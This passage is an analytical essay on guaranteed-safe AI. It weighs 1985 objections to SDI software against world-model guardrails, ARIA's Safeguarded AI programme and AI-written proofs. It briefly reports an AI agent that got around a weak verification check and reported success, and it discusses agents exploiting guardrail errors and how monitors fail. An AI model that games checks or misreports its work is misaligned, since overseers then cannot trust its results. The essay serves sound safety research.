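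Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a small game with ten possible actions. Each action gives a reward, but an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 possible theories about the rewards, all equally likely at first. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α near one rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near zero, it rejected almost every action. Values in between performed about as well as simple averaging. The theorem gives 95 per cent confidence in this game only when α is below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is overcautious.

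The game also shows why a guarantee should specify the number of steps it covers. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let many explosions happen when it allowed a 10 per cent risk at each step, because that risk would compound to about 93 per cent over 25 steps.

The paper ends with six open problems, including how to limit overcaution, how to calculate the weights quickly enough, and what to do if no theory on the list is complete and correct. Another is that neural networks would have to estimate the weights, and an AI agent might learn to exploit their errors. Bengio has since proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world without acting in it. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes how such a system could serve as a guardrail for other AI systems, and notes that his short-term plans use neural networks both for the world model and for reasoning with it.

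Experiments with learned world models have so far given mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a world model's predictions more influence over an agent did not steadily make the agent safer. Blocking actions based on those predictions helped some agents in some settings, but it could leave tasks unfinished and needed much more computation. These guardrails came without proofs, so the results aren't evidence against the verifier. They are a reason for caution about learned world models, which proponents expect to need in complicated environments.

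Dalrymple and colleagues considered the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough, and gave three replies:

- A model can state its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable.
- An AI system that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would need a world predictable enough to plan in, and people could then model that world too.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in the open.

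The reply about assumptions is right. Stating them explicitly is an advantage over tests whose assumptions nobody has written down, though a stated assumption can still be false. The reply about planning is weaker, because a planner needs to predict only the events on which its plan depends, while a guarantee has to cover every harmful side effect. The reply about uncertainty works to the extent that people can tell how wrong their model might be, since understating the error makes the guarantee look stronger than it is.

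### What ARIA is paying for

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

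Nine teams began work on applications, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them. One team is developing guarantees for AI that analyses business processes. The other is working on AI that would coordinate millions of car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries on the British electricity grid. Grid operators have not adopted the learning methods involved because those methods lack safety guarantees.

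The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned to pay for specialised AI that could write models and proofs, but general-purpose AI now seemed likely to acquire those skills anyway, so ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. In January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time. He thought the most realistic course was to control and limit the harm.

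Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, then became its director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA adds that the original plan had relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had disproved this. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, but the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. In its summer 2026 funding call, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical software, and others to attack it.

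The tools are meant to let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together while people review the most important parts. Ammann still wants the programme to extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. Monitors and backup controllers remain part of the design. The programme ends in late 2027.

The ARIA programme's published results on physical systems are preliminary. The team that ARIA features interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for guaranteed-safe AI. This is useful groundwork, but nobody has yet used it to certify a system. ARIA cites urgency and faster feedback as its reasons for turning to software. The change also moves the programme to where the model problem is smallest, because people designed the computers and networks that the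 world model has to describe.

There is good evidence that proofs help in this area. About a decade ago HACMS, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, put verified software such as the seL4 operating-system core into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, so people had the results of a trial as well as a proof.

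### What AI-written proofs can do

Verified software has long been rare, mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). This is changing quickly. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in a version of Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. On an older test that asked only for proofs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

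Those were separate problems with ready-made specifications. *Vero* (2026) tested whether AI agents could complete whole collections of verified code, and they fully succeeded in 82 of 344 runs. The agents settled on a program early and spent the rest of their time on its proof. When the proof got stuck, they kept working on it instead of rewriting the program to make it easier to verify.

Experts who guide the agents can get much further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system, in 102 days with the help of Claude Code. The core of xv6 has 6,657 lines and was not written with verification in mind. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each line of the core. A separate program checks the proof, so people did not need to read it. But the researchers planned the work in detail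 and wrote instructions three times as long as their paper.

The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the system can print only those words or one of several listed error messages. This holds no matter how the work of eight processors interleaves, and even if the power fails and comes back. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will print anything, or that one program cannot leak data to another.

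It also assumes that the hardware model is correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich modeled the processor using the official description from RISC-V International, which maintains the design. They found eleven bugs in xv6 and one in that description. This supports Smith's remark that writing proofs reveals errors, and shows that a detailed official model of a machine can still be wrong.

Other projects found mistakes that proofs had missed. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents cut the cost of verified security software by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. But one encryption component worked for only one of its settings, and another derived its keys with parts in the wrong order, although both had passed every proof. One agent got around a weak check and reported success.

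In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents wrote programs that check the answers of automatic reasoning tools, along with more than 44,000 lines of formal proof. The agents' own checks reported no problems, but independent review and deliberate attempts to break the programs revealed several errors, including a verified checker that could print the wrong verdict. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that only checks the agents cannot influence count as evidence. People still have to trust the specifications, a few small programs that read the input, and the tools that run and check everything else.

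### Which of the 1985 objections this answers

The objection that large programs take too much work to prove correct is much weaker than it was in 1985, and that work no longer looks like a permanent barrier. In 1985, the longest programs proved correct had a few hundred lines. Two researchers with AI agents have now verified a working operating system in just over three months. SDI's software, at ten million lines, would still be about 1,500 times as long as that system, and nobody has shown that the effort grows only in proportion to length.

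Automated proof also helps with two of Parnas's other complaints, about computers running at the same time and software changing constantly. The xv6 proof covers every order of events that its hardware model allows. If agents can repair a proof as quickly as they change the program, each version could at least have its own proof.

The objection about specifications remains. The encryption component with its keys in the wrong order had a valid proof but a faulty specification, as did the factoring program that returned 1 and 14. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification and use AI to help complete it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticise a draft or find cases where two drafts conflict. This should catch many mistakes, but somebody still has to decide which draft is right. Ammann expects that as agents take over the proofs, trust will depend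 increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, the parts that worried Brooks and Smith.

Faster proof also leaves the objection about models unanswered. Tegmark and Omohundro include it in their list of unsolved problems, asking for a way to measure and limit the errors in a mathematical description of a physical device. Engineers can start from a processor's official description and correct it when they find a mistake. But SDI's programmers had no such description of Soviet decoys, and nobody has one of the people AI agents will act among.

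## How the 1985 objections apply to world models of open environments

Today's sceptics argue from the lack of a complete description of people, markets or the internet. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. He concluded that nobody should expect strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. Omohundro replied at length on LessWrong, the online forum where the essay appeared and where many AI safety researchers write.

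This is essentially Smith's objection, but Dickson cites neither Smith nor Parnas. Other writers do refer to work from the 1980s. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, cites Smith's paper in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Fetzer's claim that completely reliable program verification "is not even a theoretical possibility". The blogger egdaylight connects Smith with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote in a 2020 column that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models". That is almost exactly what Smith meant by relative consistency, though Leveson was writing about safety-critical software in general. The editors of a National Academies report that she had criticised replied in Communications of the ACM that their report already supported her arguments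 and cited earlier sources for them, so the objection is not unusual, at least among safety engineers.

### What a proof of harmlessness would require

Dickson illustrates what verification can do now with the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor was defective. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, so by these rough figures perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

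The guarantees that Dickson doubts, such as the proof of safety for DNA synthesisers, are much more ambitious. Dickson argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate it in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state, and scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about one-millionth of a human brain. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

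These figures show how much one method, simulation, would require. A proof does not always need a simulation, as Omohundro pointed out. The total energy of a frictionless weight on a spring never changes, so a short proof can establish a limit on how far the weight will move without following it from moment to moment. The gatekeeper for the electric-car chargers similarly used an upper limit on household demand, without modeling any household. But nobody has proposed a comparable limit for the harm that a virus can do to a body, and Dickson's figures give some idea of how far away one is.

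Dickson also wrote that no engineered system in the world had a proof of this kind, but engineers had come closer than this suggests. Muehlhauser (2014) reported in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* that KeYmaera, a tool for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion, had already helped to verify that trains under the European Train Control System would not collide. A commenter on Dickson's essay mentioned ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Another, who had read the ACAS X paper, noted that the proof covers part of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Proofs can therefore deal with speed and distance, but they still apply to a model of the aircraft.

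A proof about a machine also has to apply to the machine actually in use. Dickson asked how the owner of a synthesiser could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no defects or hidden additions. Somebody would have to take the synthesiser apart and keep inspecting it. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the system behind it.

Dickson expected AI to give major help with verification only when it became superintelligent, if at all. That prediction now looks wrong, because AI agents already help to write proofs more than a million lines long. He granted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, but he doubted that it would supply models of physics and biology, or the initial data for them. The recent successes with verified software provide little evidence about whether it will.

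### Proofs about narrower claims

Omohundro replied that critics had misunderstood what he and Tegmark wanted to prove. He agreed that nobody can yet tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is dangerous. He wanted a synthesiser that provably cannot make any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a regulator or a government database. Proving this requires a model of the machine and its cryptographic keys, but not of the human body.

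The narrower proof would be worth having, since Omohundro noted that anyone can buy a synthesiser with no such controls for a few thousand dollars. But whoever issues the signatures must still judge which sequences are harmful. If the regulator signs a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the proof will still be valid. Ladkin dealt with human operators in the same way, by moving the uncertain part into a condition.

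Dickson had some reason to read the proposal more broadly. In the discussion he quoted Tegmark and Omohundro's statement that anyone who wants to be sure that an advanced AI system "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Proving that a system never lies would require a model of everything it might talk about.

A participant called Agustin objected that guaranteed-safe AI needs only a known upper limit on its failure rate, not a rate of zero. Dickson answered that a synthesiser with even a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest. That shows only that the limit has to be low, and a proven limit of one in a billion would be extremely useful. His better answer was that a guarantee with 50 per cent confidence would need nearly as detailed a model as one with close to 100 per cent.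 People who accept a higher risk still need a model that includes whatever might go wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list proving such probability limits among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

Some recent critics look for mathematical limits on verification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that a fixed proof system cannot verify some individual cases, however fast the computer, because they contain more information than the system can capture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents the theorem in its title as a limit on gatekeepers for AI agents. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports that even simplified versions of the task of verifying one's own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

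Omohundro had already addressed an older result of this type, that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem). He wrote that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs because they can design the ones they use so that a proof is possible. This seems right, and it applies to the newer theorems too. Those theorems also concern the left-hand side of Smith's diagram, the relation between a program and a model. Smith's objection concerns the relation between the model and the world, so it would stand even if every true statement about a model had a short proof.

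Omohundro conceded that engineers would probably have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time. Another advocate in the discussion suggested that Dickson might be satisfied if proofs were one of several layers of protection, each with its own gaps. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly argues that verification can secure many vulnerable components but cannot eliminate all risks. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The disagreement is mostly about the stronger claim that an AI agent has been proved harmless to the people and systems around it.

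### A model with no agreed list of variables

One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave an example in which the surroundings consist entirely of software. A programmer might prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or even that it always behaves as its owner intends. But the programmer would need the code of every system the program might meet to prove that it will never send a harmless-looking series of requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. Each of those systems is digital and could in principle be described exactly, but nobody has a complete list of them.

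Omohundro's remedy was to verify the server. Its designers know what it is supposed to do, so they are better placed to write the specification. But this protects only rebuilt systems, and he expected the transition from today's unverified infrastructure to be very difficult.

People and institutions make the list even harder to compile. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's cloud storage. Its world model describes each folder by its owner, its size, whether it has a backup and when an employee last opened it. The specification defines harm as the company losing its only copy of something. The agent finds an old folder, proves that a backup exists and deletes the original. But a supplier's program had been reading a price list in that folder through a public link, and it now sends out orders at the wrong prices. The proof is valid and the company still has its copy, but the world model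 left out the supplier's program, just as the design of the Thule warning system left out the moon.

The designers cannot tell when their model is complete, just as the buyer could not tell when the refrigerator was fully specified. After they add public links, they may learn that a court has ordered the company to leave certain folders untouched, or that another agent takes a missing folder to mean that a project has ended.

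A specification written in the model's terms cannot forbid harm to suppliers until the model contains them. Once it does, the designers must still decide what counts as harm, which is not a technical question. Nobody had promised the supplier access to the price list, so the deletion might count as harm or only as the end of a favour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested comparing an outcome with some normal standard, but the company and the supplier would probably choose different standards. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Engineers can state a precise relation between inputs and correct outputs for a chess program or an autopilot, but for most AI systems that relation is open to interpretation, so nobody can define their properties objectively.

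Proponents would handle unpredictable surroundings with a proof that covers everything the model allows. This works well when people know the variable but not its value, as with household demand. It does not help with a variable that nobody has included. For example, a model can allow every possible size, owner and date for a folder but leave out public links, so the proof would not cover them.

Omohundro argued that physics comes close to supplying a complete list, because the known laws cover everything in ordinary experience. Other participants disputed this, and one doubted that someone who knew only the basic theory could predict how water freezes under pressure. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, they do not determine which variables a safety model needs. Physics has no terms for suppliers, promises or harm, so somebody has to decide which arrangements of atoms these words refer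 to.

Choosing the right level of detail for a model is just as hard. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro asked what designs that guarantee protection against this kind of failure would be worth. Another participant answered that a basic-physics model of the ship's power supply would be impossibly complicated. A proof from the circuit diagram would be trivial, the participant said, because the power sources on circuit diagrams never fail. An engineer would choose a level of detail between these two, based on what has gone wrong on other ships.

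A learned world model might do better than a hand-written one, because it does not depend on a programmer to think of every variable. If its training data contained enough broken links, it might learn to expect them. But nobody can read through a list of its variables to see what is missing. Even a model that correctly predicts the effects of 9,999 deletions out of 10,000 may be unsafe, because the one it gets wrong may cause all the harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors in what the model observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates.

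Some proponents want to combine the two approaches. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a simpler, symbolic version of it for proofs. The agents would correct both models as they go and measure the error that the simplification introduces. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes verifiable models of an AI system's effects among its research aims, though it notes sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct". Neither document claims to have such a model of an open environment.

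### What Smith and Parnas later said about AI

Smith returned to these questions in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and his friend for thirty years, quotes it at length in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), which she wrote after his death in 2025. By 2019 he thought that dividing the world into objects and properties, as every model does, was the most important thing intelligence does. He called it "an achievement of intelligence, not a premise". On this view, choosing the variables may be the hardest part of building a world model.

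In the book, Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which he described as fair-minded deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He thought no approach to AI had begun to address judgment, and Mitchell believes this is still true. One of Smith's fears was that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment. The officers who disbelieved the alarm at Thule exercised judgment in roughly this sense.

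Smith also predicted that no existing or proposed form of AI would lead to genuine intelligence. That claim is much more contentious, but his argument about models does not depend on it, because even a highly intelligent person writing the storage agent's world model could forget the supplier.

In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 column in *Communications of the ACM*, Parnas criticized AI on engineering grounds, writing that its methods can produce devices that are untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous. As in 1985, he objected to heuristics, or rules of thumb. He argued that people can use them safely because they usually notice when following a rule would be stupid, while a computer simply follows it. He put machine learning in the same category because a program that learns from incomplete or biased experience may fail in unusual situations.

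He thought that programs that almost always work can be especially dangerous, because people come to depend on them and may not notice when they fail. He also warned against trusting demonstrations. As an examiner of a 1967 doctoral thesis, he had watched a program that seemed to understand drawings and questions about them. When he tried it himself, he repeatedly found examples that made it fail.

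Parnas wrote in the column that computers still could not reliably read distorted letters, and that neural networks generally did worse than conventional programs. Modern AI has made both statements out of date. His point about trust does not depend on them, and a more capable program gives people more reason to rely on it before they know where it fails.

In a 2018 talk, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, Parnas allowed the use of heuristics where the correctness of the result does not depend on the correctness of the heuristic's choices. He did not discuss guaranteed-safe AI, but using an AI system to search for a proof meets his condition, because a small program checks the proof and rejects a bad one. Relying on a learned world model does not meet it, because an error in the model may make the guarantee wrong.

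He also had a more favorable view of models than Smith did. One of his examples is a study of heating and cooling in buildings. An AI program turned on the heating or cooling in each room as needed, while experienced engineers used a model of how heat flowed through the building, including its orientation and the sunlight on its walls. The engineers' system kept the temperature steadier and used less energy. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a reply to a reader, he wrote that his concern was about programs that lack "solid mathematical models". Buildings are well suited to such models because engineers can check the predictions against a thermometer every day.

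### The six characteristics in two AI systems

Parnas doesn't apply his six characteristics of the SDI software to AI in these two later pieces, and neither do Dickson and Omohundro. The ratings below are a new use of his list, and he might disagree with them. They compare a controller for a small part of a power grid, such as the chargers on a street, with a general agent that can browse, write messages, buy things and run programs on the internet. "Holds" means the system shares SDI's difficulty in full.

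| SDI's characteristic | Controller for part of a power grid | General agent on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can be certain how the things it deals with will behave | In part: demand and weather vary, but engineers know the equipment and have years of records | Holds: nobody can list how people, organisations and other programs will respond |
| Nobody can predict which of its own parts will still work | In part: single faults are familiar, but a storm can cause many at once | In part: outside services fail or change without notice, but the agent can often wait and try again |
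| Nobody can test it under realistic conditions before it is needed | Fails: engineers can use recorded data, then one real street | In part: people can try it on small real tasks, but not on every kind of task it may get |
| People have no time to intervene or repair it during use | Fails: a backup can switch off the chargers, and repairs can follow | In part: people can stop it and correct it, but cannot undo some of its actions |
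| It has absolute deadlines and an unpredictable amount to calculate | In part: the deadlines are strict, but engineers know how many devices there are | Fails: most tasks can wait |
| It joins many large programs that different teams keep changing | In part: it has several suppliers, but the grid operator can control the changes | Holds: countless organisations change their websites and services whenever they like |

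The grid controller shares none of the characteristics in full, and it has many advantages that SDI lacked, including a physical theory that engineers have tested for more than a century. Its ratings would be worse if the same program controlled millions of chargers across a country. All of them might respond to a price signal in the same second, and a trial on one street would not reveal the problem. The Eastport group's plan to test battle groups separately had the same weakness.

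The two characteristics that hold in full for the general agent concern knowledge of its surroundings. Smith's objection depends mostly on these two, so it applies to a proof about such an agent almost as strongly as it did to SDI. The agent differs most from SDI on testing, repair and deadlines. Parnas's objection depends mainly on the lack of testing and repair, so it applies less strongly to the agent, whose developers can do at least some of both. Deliberate opposition, by other people or by the AI system itself, would make both systems more like SDI, because an opponent can search for the cases that the model and the tests have missed.

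### Small beginnings and irreversible failures

Suppose a company lets an agent make purchases of up to £20 each. On the first day it makes 1,000 purchases and gets two wrong. The company has lost at most £40 and can study both failures. It can stop the agent, correct it, run it again for a month and then raise the limit to £50. The developers did not need to write a complete model of online shopping beforehand. They learn from the mistakes what their model left out, as the engineers at Thule did from false alarms.

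SDI's programmers could do none of this, so a sceptic who applies Parnas's conclusion about SDI to every AI agent overstates the case. By Parnas's own standard, ordinary use can make software trustworthy. He also wrote in 2017 that AI methods are least risky where people can accept a wrong answer or no answer, as many chatbot users can.

The record of small purchases, however, is weak evidence of what the agent would do with £1 million or with a different kind of task. Developers also replace AI models frequently, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

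The comparison with SDI becomes much closer when the first serious failure is irreversible. An AI system that designs organisms for release into the wild might do well in a thousand laboratory trials, but the first release would be the first test of its model of the world outside the laboratory. If that model was badly wrong, nobody could recall the organism and try again. Further releases would provide better evidence about the model only by repeating the risk. The high stakes make a proof more attractive, but the proof would depend on a model of an ecosystem, which is among the hardest kinds of model to build.

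It also matters how well people understand the system they are trying to control. SDI's programmers would have written its code and could have looked up why it did something, whereas nobody writes the individual connections of a neural network. Parnas thought that people cannot trust a device unless they know how it works. Gatekeepers are meant to avoid this problem by checking only the action that the AI system proposes. This works for the chargers, where the gatekeeper's own model is adequate. Where that model is poor, the gatekeeper may approve a harmful action, and people are again relying on an AI system they do not understand.

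Tegmark would like to replace the network altogether. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described an automated method that analyses a network trained to add numbers, writes an ordinary program that does the same thing and proves that the program works for all numbers. He called it a toy example. *The Singapore Consensus* also lists this approach, and gives the example of a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket and can usually write the method down as a program, but cannot write down how she recognises her mother. The approach may therefore stop working for abilities like recognition. An agent in an open environment depends heavily on these, because it has to recognise a supplier or a patient before it can apply any rule about them.

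## First point of dispute: can the gap between model and world be bounded?

Nobody in this dispute claims that a world model has to be perfect. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI need the model's errors to be small, and they need to know how small. They could then add a number for the error to the risk they have proved in the model, which would give a limit on the risk in the world. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can find that number.

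### How an error in the model weakens a guarantee

A typical guarantee limits the probability of harm within T steps to ε, but only in the model. To turn this into a claim about the world, we need a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the truth.

A standard measure of the gap is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two descriptions assign to the same event. Suppose a model of a computer network gives each message a 99 per cent chance of arriving once and a 1 per cent chance of being lost. In reality, 98 per cent arrive once, 1 per cent are lost and 1 per cent arrive twice. The largest error in the model's probability for any event is one percentage point, so the distance is 0.01. It would be 0 if the model were exactly right, and 1 if the model assigned zero probability to everything that actually happens.

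Let δ be an upper limit on this distance at every step, whatever has happened so far and whatever the AI system does next. Now imagine running the system in the model and in the world side by side, from the same starting point:

1. As long as the two histories are identical, the system observes the same things in both and chooses the same action.
2. Because the model's predictions are off by at most δ, we can match the outcomes of the two runs so that they diverge at each step with a probability of at most δ.
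3. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the runs diverge within T steps with a probability of at most Tδ.
4. If the runs never diverge, any harm in the world is also harm in the model, and that has a probability of at most ε.

Adding the two probabilities gives the result:

```
Pr( harm in the world within T steps )  ≤  ε + Tδ
```

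Take an ε of one in a million, a δ of one in 100,000 and 10,000 steps, which is about a week for an agent that acts once a minute:

```
0.000001 + (10,000 × 0.00001)  =  0.100001
```

Accounting for the model's error raises the limit on the risk from the proven one in a million to about one in ten. A better proof would hardly help, because even with an ε of one in a billion, the limit would still be about one in ten.

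The true risk may be far below this limit or close to it. Suppose an agent deletes 10,000 of a company's files, and each deletion has a one in 100,000 chance of breaking something the model leaves out. The chance of at least one such accident is about 9.5 per cent.

To lower the limit to one in 10,000 over the same number of steps, the designers would need a δ of less than one in 100 million. If an event does not occur in n independent observations, they can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n. They would therefore need some 300 million such observations, which would cover only one event in one kind of situation.

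A shorter horizon reduces the risk only if a monitor detects that the world has departed from the model and a backup program acts before any harm occurs. The gatekeeper for the electric-car chargers approved only three steps at a time, which adds just 3δ to each approval, but over a week the additions come to the same total as with a longer horizon.

Total variation is also stricter than necessary, because it counts every difference, including those that don't matter. Designers can leave out of the comparison anything they know has no influence on harm, but the measure still doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. If a model predicts a load of exactly 60 kilowatts and the true load is 60.1, the distance is 1, the maximum, even though the error is harmless.

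### What a set of models changes

A set of models that allows a range of loads doesn't have this problem. A guarantee that holds for every model in the set also holds in the world, without the term Tδ, as long as the world behaves like one of those models.

The doubt is now about whether the world really is in the set. If q is the probability that it is not, then

```
Pr( harm in the world )  ≤  ε + q
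```

With a q of 1 per cent and an ε of one in a million, the limit is 1.0001 per cent, and ε is again only a tiny part of it. If the world lies just outside the set, the earlier formula still applies, with δ as the distance to the nearest model in the set.

Designers can reduce q by making the set larger, but then the gatekeeper blocks more. Suppose the engineers allowed for household demand on the street rising by up to 15 kilowatts in each quarter-hour instead of 5. Demand could then grow from 60 to 105 kilowatts in three quarter-hours, which is over the limit even with every charger switched off.

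Engineers can justify a narrower range if they know how many houses there are and what their fuses allow. The proof can't supply that knowledge, and without it, q is as hard to estimate as δ.

### Why the error is hard to measure

The obvious way to estimate δ is to compare the model's predictions with records of past behaviour, but a new AI system may behave differently.

A hospital might have records of 100,000 patients, some given drug A and others drug B, but none given both. These records would be the same whether the combination is harmless or fatal. A model in which the combination is harmless would fit all 100,000 cases. If the combination is actually fatal, another million cases of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. An AI system that relied on the model might well propose giving both drugs, since the model predicts two benefits and no harm.

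The problem remains even when the records contain a few examples of a situation. Suppose a situation makes up one in 10,000 of the records, and the model is completely wrong about it but right everywhere else. The model's average error on the records is only 0.0001. If the new system spends half its time in that situation, the average error rises to 0.5. A system that searches for attractive plans may end up in such situations more often, because the model's errors can make a plan look attractive.

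An omitted variable can be even harder to detect. If it never changed during data collection, it leaves no trace in the data, just as radar recordings made before the first moonrise at Thule could not have contained the moon's echo. Other variables have effects outside the data being collected. For example, the storage agent's mistake with the price list would appear in the supplier's accounts, but the company's own records would show a successful deletion.

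People can address this by deliberately trying actions that the records do not cover, or by relying on a theory that holds beyond the data. Astronomers can predict the path of a newly discovered comet because the law of gravity applies to it as much as to the planets. Whether the gap can be bounded for a particular AI system therefore depends largely on whether anyone has such a theory of its surroundings, or at least a complete description of them.

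### Where verified software goes wrong

Computers and networks should be the easiest surroundings to describe, because people designed them and wrote manuals for them. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined how accurate such descriptions are by studying IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent.

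The researchers read the code, tested it with a simulated unreliable network and disc, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The verified protocols | 0 | None |
| The "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network and the disc | 11 | A server crashed because it expected each request to arrive in one piece |
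| The specifications | 2 | A test meant to check for inconsistent data could never fail |
| The tools that run the proofs | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to program, the researchers searched for more than eight months, and mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The 16 bugs they did find were at the boundary between the verified code and its surroundings. The code at that boundary was usually only a few hundred lines long.

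Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A lost message could permanently hide an update from some users. A duplicate could overwrite new data with old, so a user could see the reply to a request but not the request. The model of a network in which no message arrives twice contains the same mistake.

In another case, the crash involved Verdi's verified code itself. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that Verdi had generated from the verified code ran out of memory. The proof did not cover memory use. In IronFleet, the researchers changed seven lines to stop the program discarding repeated requests, and it still passed verification because the specification did not require it to discard them. The developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider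 it a mistake, but they added a comment to the code explaining it.

These results can support either side. Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang, so the proofs had not produced reliable systems. But the mistaken assumptions were concentrated in a small amount of code, and ordinary testing could find most of them. The testing tools the researchers built detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its shim layer.

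Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system or the hardware. No one can calculate δ from the number of bugs alone, because that would also require knowing how often each bug would affect a running system.

### Seventeen years of seL4

The operating-system kernel seL4 has a longer record. In July 2009 its developers completed the main proof, which shows that the code behaves as its specification requires. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has since found a case where the verified code departs from the specification, despite hundreds of tests for every change and more than a decade of use.

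The foundation is describing its own product, but its account agrees with other evidence. The foundation quotes researchers who spent six years of computer time trying to make CompCert, a verified compiler, produce wrong code. In CompCert's central part, they found none of the bugs that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

The foundation also publishes a list of what the proofs take for granted. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following assumptions:

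- about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors, and a similar amount for other processors, are correct;
- the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it;
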